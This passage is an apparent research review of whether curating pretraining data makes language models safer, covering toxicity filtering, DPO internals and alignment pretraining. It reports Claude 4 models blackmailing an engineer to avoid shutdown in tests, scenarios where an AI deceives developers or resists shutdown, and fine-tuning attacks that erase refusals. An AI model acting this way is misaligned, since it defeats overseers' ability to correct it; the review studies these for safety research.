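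The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic problems told as stories, and plain coding tasks. None of these contain anything a toxicity classifier is meant to flag, and a usefulness score aimed at mathematics tests might even rate the arithmetic problems highly. Reddy and colleagues treat the idea that such examples weaken safety as a possibility to investigate. If they do weaken it, the same text can be useful by one target and harmful by another, and the program needs both targets to detect the conflict.

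This experiment used a static selection of fine-tuning data and measured compliance with dangerous requests, not toxicity. It shows that gradient scores can help with safety at the scale of a real post-training dataset when the target consists of unsafe answers. Pretraining uses far more text and changes the model much more.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test of the premise would be to pretrain a model from scratch with online selection, then measure its toxicity before and after post-training. A limited search found no such test, but one may exist.

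The closest substitute is the main experiment by Coalson and colleagues. They pretrained models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, going through a billion tokens of OpenWebText four times. For tokens that their method had marked as toxic, they reversed the training signal:

loss = −Σ log p(benign tokens) + Σ log p(toxic tokens)

The first sum is the usual one and rewards the model for predicting the text. The second penalises it for giving a marked token a high probability. This goes beyond selection, which would only skip the toxic tokens. The method also marked them in advance with an already trained model, whereas online selection would judge each text as it arrived.

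After pretraining, the team applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Ordinary pretraining | Ordinary, then DPO | Toxic documents removed | Toxic tokens penalised | Penalised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 33.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
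| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 40.3% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 43.3% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 47.8% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 9.2% |

Penalising toxic tokens reduced toxicity far more than removing toxic documents did, and most of its advantage over ordinary pretraining remained after DPO. This supports the idea that the choice of pretraining data can still affect the finished model. The team did not apply DPO to the models trained on filtered documents, so the table doesn't show whether filtering's smaller benefit would also last.

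Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to help define the toxic examples and to grade the models, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. Under Detoxify, the share of prompts for which Pythia-1B produced a toxic continuation fell from 59.1% to 6.5%. When they graded the outputs with a classifier trained to detect subtler hostility, the share fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, a much smaller but still large improvement.

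The penalty also made the models worse at predicting harmless text. Perplexity rose by about 4% for the smallest model, 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. With the penalty, Pythia-1B predicted harmless text worse than an ordinary model less than half its size. The researchers attribute the greater damage in larger models to the small amount of training data. They expect the damage to shrink with more data, but they did not test this.

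An experiment on online selection could borrow most of this design. It would compare random sampling, OPUS with its usual target, OPUS with a toxic set subtracted, and an ordinary toxicity filter, with the same pool and number of training tokens for each. A classifier that played no part in the selection should grade the models. Part of the answer wouldn't require a new training run. If the OPUS team recorded which texts OPUS chose and rejected in its existing runs, they could run a toxicity classifier over both groups and see whether the chosen texts were less toxic.

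## Whether harmful behaviour is easier to avoid than to remove

The third premise is that harmful behaviour is easier to avoid than to remove. There is good evidence that removal is often shallow and that later training can undo it. The evidence that avoidance lasts longer is much weaker, and some harmful behaviour doesn't come from harmful text. The experiments in this section either trained finished models further or used datasets prepared before training, so none of them used online selection.

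### What further training on clean text leaves behind

Gehman and colleagues tried to remove toxicity from GPT-2 by continuing its pretraining on about 150,000 documents that Perspective had rated non-toxic. For comparison, they trained another copy on toxic documents. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
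| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After more training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Training on clean text cut toxicity by almost three quarters when the model wrote without a prompt, but only by a third when the prompt was toxic. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced toxicity far less, from 88% to 81% for toxic prompts.

Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples are more salient to a model and therefore harder to unlearn. They tested neither idea. A simpler explanation is the small amount of clean text, which equalled about 2% of the roughly 8 million documents GPT-2 had already been trained on. The experiment shows that brief further training on clean text leaves much of the toxicity in place, but longer training might have removed more.

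The paper also lacks the comparison that the premise needs, which is a GPT-2 trained only on clean text from the start. Its test of CTRL does not replace that comparison, because CTRL had also learned from web text. CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters and imitates a type of source named by a special token. With the token for Wikipedia, it still produced toxic text for 82% of toxic prompts and 44% of non-toxic ones. This would count against avoidance if the model had been trained only on Wikipedia, as Gehman and colleagues say it was, but by their description of the set-up, it is the same CTRL model with a different token.

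### How preference training bypasses toxic output

Developers now rely more on preference training than on extra clean text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium before and after DPO to see what happens to the parts that produce toxic words.

For each token, the model carries a list of 1,024 numbers, x, from layer to layer. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons that read this list and add to it. A neuron has two vectors of its own: a key k, which determines when it responds, and a value v, which is what it adds. Together, the neurons in a layer add

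Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small values just below zero. A neuron whose key matches x therefore adds a lot of its value vector, and one whose key doesn't match adds almost nothing.

To find the toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 561,808 online comments. The classifier learned a direction in the model's internal space that separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. Many of these vectors raise the probability of swearwords or insults. Subtracting one of them from x at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

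The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer ordinary text over toxic text. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia, with one ordinary and one toxic continuation in each pair. About 6,000 pairs were enough to lower the toxicity score to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting text.

The toxic value vectors were still there, practically unchanged, like the rest of the model. But x had shifted by the time it reached the toxic neurons, so it matched their keys less well and those neurons responded less.

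The shift came from tiny changes in the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. Since σ gives an inactive neuron a small negative output, the neuron subtracts a little of its value vector from x. DPO had moved these vectors slightly toward the toxic region, so subtracting them pushed x away from it. Each push is tiny, but they add up because more than 70,000 neurons come before the most toxic one the researchers studied.

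They then undid the effect of the training by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Multiplying a key by ten can't change the sign of x · k, so apart from the effect of bias terms, which the paper's formulas omit, it can't enlarge the region in which a neuron responds, although the paper describes it that way. It must instead work by amplifying responses that DPO had weakened but not eliminated. For example, if DPO reduced x · k from 2 to 0.2 for some prompt, multiplying k by ten would bring it back to 2.

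*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, the researchers set the 256 most toxic neurons in the pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity. If DPO worked mainly by quietening those neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

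The rest of the effect was spread across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed less in the toxic direction and the others pushed more, leaving a small net reduction in each layer. But Yang and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that the value vectors hardly changed.

Both papers attribute the small changes to a penalty in DPO that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The removal may therefore be shallow partly because of how developers choose to train, and a method without that penalty might remove more but also do more damage to the model's other abilities. Neither team examined a model pretrained on clean text. Such a model might lack the toxic neurons or have weaker ones that someone could amplify in the same way.

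### How easily fine-tuning undoes safety training

Safety training can be reversed without editing neurons. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat and tested them on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after one pass of fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about pictures.

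| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks raised the rate far more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised it from 1.8% to 91.8%, and ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first raised it to 87.3%. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 500 of them, the rate after fine-tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the rate before fine-tuning.

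These results show that safety training is fragile, but they support the premise less than they seem to. The behaviour that weakened was refusal, which post-training had added. Leaving toxic pages out of pretraining doesn't teach a model to refuse. Whatever its pretraining data contained, a model that has learned to follow instructions will tend to follow harmful ones too unless it has also learned to refuse them.

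Qi and colleagues expected stricter selection of pretraining data to reduce the range and severity of harmful behaviour but not to prevent it, because a model can generalise from acceptable text to harmful output.

### When to start

Online selection acts from the first training step, so it matters whether early steps have a special influence on safety. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each.

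The safety material came from an earlier project, Safety Pretraining, which alters harmful pages instead of discarding them. It included harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and, in some runs, a special tag that marks harmful text. The models trained only on safe text until this material was added, either at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Never adding it amounts to using a static filter that removes everything harmful, so this schedule is the closest to pure avoidance.

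The team tested the models at three stages. They first measured how often the base models continued a harmful text when given its beginning. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and tested them with harmful requests from four standard collections. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested safety again.

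With ordinary text generation, the base models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning.

The mathematics fine-tuning produced the clearest differences, but the paper gives three versions of the best schedule. The best starting point is 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining in the abstract, roughly 20% in the main text, and 0% or 20% in the caption to the relevant chart. The paper plots the attack success rates without listing them. All three versions include 20%, so a fairly early start probably protected the models best, though the exact point is uncertain.

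The best time to introduce the safety material also depended on how the model generated text. The tag makes it possible to use SafeBeam, a method in which the model generates ten continuations in parallel and repeatedly drops the half that it predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag. With SafeBeam, the models trained on the safety material from the start were the safest, both before and after the mathematics training. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer training strengthens the link between the tag and harmful text.

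An online method that only rejects harmful text would most resemble the safe-only schedule, which did worst in the base-model test. This gives some reason to doubt the premise, but the study compared the schedules with one another and not with a model trained on unaltered web text, so it doesn't show that avoiding harmful text is worse than doing nothing. Schedules that started earlier also included more safety material in total. Sam and colleagues reply that the amount can't be the whole explanation, because more material did not consistently make a model safer. The variation they report for ordinary generation comes from sampling each model's output five times, so it doesn't measure how much a second pretraining run would differ.

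If the result holds, it may be best to leave out harmful text early in training and add it later with explanations. An online method could do this by changing its target partway through training, but the study used datasets prepared in advance.

### Avoidance wears off too

If later training can undo removal, it might also undo the benefits of starting with clean data. The best-controlled evidence comes from models that generate images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model (1.2 billion parameters in its main part) on sets of about 8 million images with different numbers of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They then generated 10,000 images from each model, 90% of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe content, and used a classifier to judge the results.

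Next, they fine-tuned every model on a small set of about 3,100 attractive images. Four separate classifiers had judged the whole set safe.

| Unsafe share of the original training images | Unsafe outputs before fine-tuning | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Every model became less safe, and the cleanest one worsened the most. Its lead over the most contaminated model fell from 9.8 points to 6.9, so most of the benefit remained. But a developer would gain less than the artificially contaminated sets suggest. The original collection was 1.2% unsafe, and the advantage of removing all its unsafe content fell from 4.0 points to 1.3, which is only just distinguishable from chance with 10,000 images per model.

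The original fine-tuning was extreme, with around 1,600 passes through the small collection, but a later run with one twentieth of the steps raised the cleanest model's rate by the same 8.7 points on a smaller set of prompts. Friedrich and colleagues plausibly suggest that the fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones. If so, the rates rose because the models became more capable and had nothing to make them refuse, not because they relearned anything harmful.

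Avoidance was also incomplete from the start. The model trained without any image the filter had flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images for about one prompt in six. Removing every image flagged by any of the four classifiers lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The researchers conclude that a model can combine harmless elements into something unsafe.

Cutting the share of unsafe material from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by only 0.9 points, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered unsafe output by 4.0 points. If text behaves similarly, a selection method that halved the number of toxic pages in a heavily contaminated pool would do little to reduce toxic output. Text may behave differently, though, and these models had no equivalent of a language model's training to refuse.

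### Removal has improved, unevenly

Whether harmful behaviour is easier to avoid than to remove also depends on how well removal works, and post-training has changed a great deal since 2023. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with the tendency of its Claude 4 models to sometimes take seriously harmful actions on their own initiative in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

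Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in post-training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model worked as an agent with software tools. They argue that in this unfamiliar setting the model reverted to expectations from pretraining, probably including some from science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

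This diagnosis gives avoidance some support, since it means that pretraining text can still shape behaviour in situations that later training did not cover. But the remedies all came after pretraining. One was to train the model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests. About 10,000 examples lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Yet training on test-like scenarios did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

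A less direct approach generalised better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, this training matched the best result on the tests, and the model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, they trained on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

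In related work, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. They found that identical fine-tuning could then produce different values in two models, depending on which documents each was trained on.

Post-training can change behaviour broadly, but developers can't yet rely on it to do so. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The methods that carried over better relied on particular datasets that Kutasov and colleagues had refined over many attempts. In one case, leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution raised the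 rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%.

### Which behaviours the premise fits

The claim that harmful behaviour is easier to avoid than to remove is most convincing for abusive language. In experiments by Coalson and colleagues, removing toxic documents before training led to fewer toxic outputs than ordinary pretraining followed by DPO. The difference was 2.6 points for the smallest model and between 6.9 and 12.8 points for the larger ones, though the same classifier filtered the documents and graded the outputs. Sam and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Korbak and others, in which models of about 100 million parameters became less toxic when human preferences guided pretraining than when they guided fine-tuning.

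These comparisons are about how well each approach works, but how easy it is also depends on the time and computing it takes. Lee and colleagues needed about 6,000 pairs of short texts to halve GPT-2 medium's toxicity, and they could have adjusted the pairs and tried again the same day. A developer who changes a pretraining filter has to pretrain the model again. For the models in the timing study, which are small by current standards, each run took about a week on 32 H100 chips.

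The premise that harmful behaviour is easier to avoid than to remove mostly fails for compliance with dangerous requests, because refusal has to be taught. The timing study suggests that leaving out harmful material entirely may even make refusal harder to teach. A toxicity filter would also miss much of the relevant text, because people can ask for dangerous things politely. When Qi and colleagues ran the 100 harmful requests from their attack through two toxicity classifiers, Perspective flagged 4% and Detoxify flagged 6%. Dangerous knowledge is different from willingness to help, and removing it before training may last longer than removing it afterwards.

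Misbehaviour by AI agents falls somewhere in between. If it comes partly from fiction about rogue machines, avoiding that fiction could help in principle. But the text to avoid would be well-written novels and film plots, and there is no obvious reason why a toxicity classifier or a usefulness score would reject them. Kutasov and colleagues instead tested leaving the old stories in and adding better ones.

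## Whether a model is safer for not having seen harmful text

The fourth premise is that a model is safer after post-training if it has not seen harmful text. Base models trained on less toxic text do generally produce less toxic output. After post-training, the effect depends on the kind of harm and on how developers try to control it, and in several experiments the model with the cleanest pretraining data ended up worse. All of these experiments used datasets prepared before training, so none tested online selection.

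### Less abuse, but less ability to recognise it

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested models with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on versions of C4 with different amounts of toxic text removed. The strictest filter removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.3 and left 61% of the data. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The model trained on inversely filtered data, with the least toxic documents removed, was the best at identifying toxicity on every test set.

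The researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before testing it, but this did not close the gap. Recognising toxic text matters for safety because an assistant needs this ability to moderate comments or to decline to join in an insult.

Filtering also affected question answering on unrelated subjects. The strictest filter lowered scores by 2.7% on average, while the inverse filter raised them by 1.7%. Having less data may explain some of the loss, but it can't explain all of it, because the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and still raised scores. The team didn't repeat the 28 pretraining runs because they were expensive, so small differences may be noise.

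Changes to the pretraining data often raised or lowered both a model's toxic output and its ability to identify toxicity. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2% and identification by 1.3%. Filtering C4 for quality increased both, perhaps because well-edited writing includes a lot of profanity and sexual content. The researchers recommended using pretraining to teach models to identify toxicity and later methods to curb toxic output, but they did not test whether those methods work better on a model that has seen more toxic text.

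### Why a rare concept may be hard to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They started from evidence that post-training tends to bypass toxic behaviour without removing its source. They reasoned that if the source remains, a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity might be easier to control.

Their explanation relies on how models seem to store concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of the lists of numbers that a model carries from layer to layer. A model knows far more concepts than its lists have numbers, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and some concepts have to share. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

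Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way.

Entanglement matters for steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. In an invented example where the activations are a list of two numbers, toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and medical vocabulary has the direction (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. Moving the activations five units away from toxicity also moves them four units away from medical vocabulary. If the medical direction were (0.28, 0.96), the same steering would move them only 1.4 units away from it.

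Li and colleagues suspected that concepts become more entangled when they are rare in the training data. They tested this with a tiny model whose lists held only four numbers. Its training data came from three random processes, each of which produced four distinct sequences of symbols. The model therefore had to fit 12 directions into four dimensions. Even with the best possible arrangement, the largest overlap in such a model is at least

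√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

The researchers varied how often one process appeared in the data and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When the process was rare, its sequences were much more entangled than those of the other processes. As it became more common, their entanglement fell sharply toward the others' level of about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on filtered text might store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for unrelated things.

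### Adding 4chan to the training data

To test the idea on real text, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about 1 billion parameters. They used C4 as clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. For each mixture, they trained two models with different random seeds. The runs used 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

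They steered the models by shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They tried three strengths of steering, as well as a prompt that asked for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, and DPO on general preference data. Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives Perspective's ratings of the continuations on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss, measured on ordinary web text, shows how much each method damages the model's general ability to predict text.

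| Method | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
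| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model without any intervention, but became less toxic than the clean model with every method of control. Weak steering gave the most attractive result, lowering the ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 16.3 while hardly affecting the loss. After supervised fine-tuning, however, the 4chan model was less toxic by only about two points on either test.

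Steering worked better as the share of 4chan text increased, up to 10%. Beyond that, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. General ability changed little. The models scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

### How much the 4chan experiment proves

Li and colleagues' striking result can't settle whether to filter toxic text, although they present it as a definitive answer. Their "clean" model was trained on C4, and Mendu and colleagues classified 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic. The experiment therefore compares a small amount of toxic text with a much larger and more extreme amount. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the toxic pages that remain in C4.

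Strong steering is also less impressive than its toxicity scores suggest. It raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7% to 4%. A model damaged that much may produce less abuse partly because its writing makes less sense in general.

The same steering strength raised the clean model's loss by much less, so it is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. Strong steering of the clean model gave a loss of 2.88, and medium steering of the 4chan model gave 2.85. At these losses, the 4chan model did far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers also used ToxiGen to find which attention heads represented toxicity. If they took the steering directions from the same data, ToxiGen was an easier test for steering than RealToxicityPrompts.

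DPO lowered the clean model's RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 29.7. This result also calls for caution, because the preference data rewarded generally better answers and did not specifically target toxicity, unlike the pairs that Lee and colleagues used. Targeted pairs might control the clean model just as well, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

All the scores came from Perspective, which often misses contempt expressed in civil language. Training on 4chan might make slurs easy to find and suppress while leaving that kind of contempt in place.

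The evidence for the explanation is also indirect. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny model. In Olmo-1B, they trained a simple classifier on each attention head to tell toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones. With 25% 4chan text, average accuracy was about one point higher than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. That supports the idea that the representation is clearer, but the models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving beyond 10% 4chan text, where steering began to work less well. Lower entanglement should also have reduced the damage from steering, but strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model, possibly because the same steering setting pushes that model further.

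An automated attack gave even weaker evidence. Without steering, it made the clean model comply with 80% of harmful requests and the 4chan model with 82%. With strong steering, these rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The 7.5-point gap could be due to chance, since the test used 200 requests, or to the damage that strong steering had done to the 4chan model.

A limited search found no direct replication at this size or a larger one. Larger models may behave differently, as they did in the tests by Mohri and colleagues, where filters helped small models but limited the performance of larger ones after enough training.

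In contrast, Coalson and colleagues found that removing toxic documents before pretraining reduced toxic output more than applying DPO after ordinary pretraining. Penalising toxic tokens worked better still, and the models trained this way had seen toxic text but learned to make it less likely. This fits the view of Li and colleagues that exposure can be useful, but not their suggestion that the base model should first become more toxic. Neither team compared models pretrained on web text with and without an ordinary toxicity filter after giving both the same toxicity-focused DPO, which is the comparison most needed to test the premise.

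### Refusing dangerous requests

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison with ordinary web text for refusals, because it included a model trained on unaltered pages. The later timing study by Sam and colleagues used safety material from this project but had no such model. Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They then instruction-tuned all the models on data that included refusals, and afterwards fine-tuned them on school mathematics.

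After the mathematics training, the model pretrained on raw data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on pages with a score of 0. Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them.

Using this static filter is closer to what a developer might do than adding 4chan posts is. But keeping only the safest of six bands is stricter than removing abuse, and also discards useful pages on difficult subjects. The difference is only five points, and the comparison has no range across repeated pretraining runs. The comparison is decent evidence that strict filtering doesn't make refusals last longer, and weaker evidence that it makes them wear off faster.

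Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied whether the last text in pretraining affects how well refusals survive in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They trained six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy received educational web pages, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then received the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

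At that point, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied DPO with ordinary preference data, which lowered every copy's refusal rate. The rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy that ended pretraining on web pages and by 24.0 points in the one that ended on safety text. The gap was widest on XSTest, one of the three sets of harmful requests, where the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points.

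The result held across three repetitions of the post-training, on a second family of models, and when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. A developer who tested the models only after instruction tuning would have missed the difference.

The other four copies gained little or no protection. One had ended on pages from another filtered web corpus, and another on text about values and how AI models should behave, so general discussion of good behaviour was not enough in this set-up. But the safety text combined harmful examples with criticism of them, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It doesn't support adding abusive text on its own. It also doesn't test a toxicity filter, because the web filter selected for quality.

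The safety text also had to come last. It gave no protection when the researchers put it earlier and ended training on filtered web text. The effect also nearly vanished when the final text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of all the training before it. The usefulness of a harmful page may therefore depend on when the model sees it during pretraining.

### When filtering makes refusals easier

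Filtering doesn't always make a model harder to control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical text, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. It then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else.

Replacing individual medical tokens with a blank marker made this easier. The resulting model refused medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

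The researchers attribute the success of token removal to the model's unfamiliarity with medical words. To refuse correctly, the model only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it hadn't. Toxicity is different because a filtered model still knows nearly all the words in a hateful sentence and has missed only how people combine them to demean someone. The researchers found some support for this in another test, where filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

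If this explanation is right, the premise is more plausible for a specialised field with its own vocabulary than for insults. We could also infer little about biology from results on toxicity, or vice versa.

### Adding good examples of AI behaviour

A model may pick up some harmful tendencies from training text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, the largest in this group of experiments. Each model's pretraining used about 500 billion tokens of web text, and its midtraining used another 50 billion.

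The team trained four versions. One used unfiltered data. For another, they removed the 9.3% of pretraining data made up of documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively. The other two used unfiltered data plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

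To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. In each, an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Scenarios based on articles had matching artificial documents, while those based on textbooks did not. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

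| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, but adding good examples helped much more. The benefit also extended to the textbook questions, so the models had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. Using both methods worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

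The advantage lasted through post-training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

The model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues may have found the same effect, in which early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when the team added such documents only near the end of base-model training, the finished model could end up worse. Bad examples therefore don't reliably improve a model, and their timing seems to matter a great deal.

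Filtering and adding were not exact opposites in this experiment. The filter removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so the filtered model learned little about how an AI assistant behaves in a crisis. The documents about good behaviour often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. Some of their benefit may come from showing the harmful option along with a reason to reject it.

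The test offered only two choices, so random answers would be misaligned half the time, and the unfiltered base model's 45% may partly reflect guessing. Choosing an answer is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with software tools. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 H100 hours. The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points, and they did not prevent the emergent misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code.

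Still, a fall from 45% to 9% is far too large to be explained by small differences between runs. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training gave most of the benefit after post-training, with a misalignment rate of 15.2% compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

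### What this means for selection at each step

A selection rule that always rejects toxic text might remove material that later control methods rely on. The utility score can't measure this loss because it covers only one training step, and any benefit of toxic text would appear after another stage of training, perhaps weeks later.

Selecting text by its usefulness score may not remove toxic text in any case. In the experiments on C4, filtering for quality made models better at answering questions but also more likely to produce abuse. A program that looks for pages resembling exam questions could have the same effect. Developers would therefore do better to choose the amount of toxic text deliberately than to select text by usefulness alone.

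An online method could include some toxic text by reserving a fixed share of each batch for it, such as one text in a batch of 32, or about 3%. It could also change that share during training, which a single static filter can't do.

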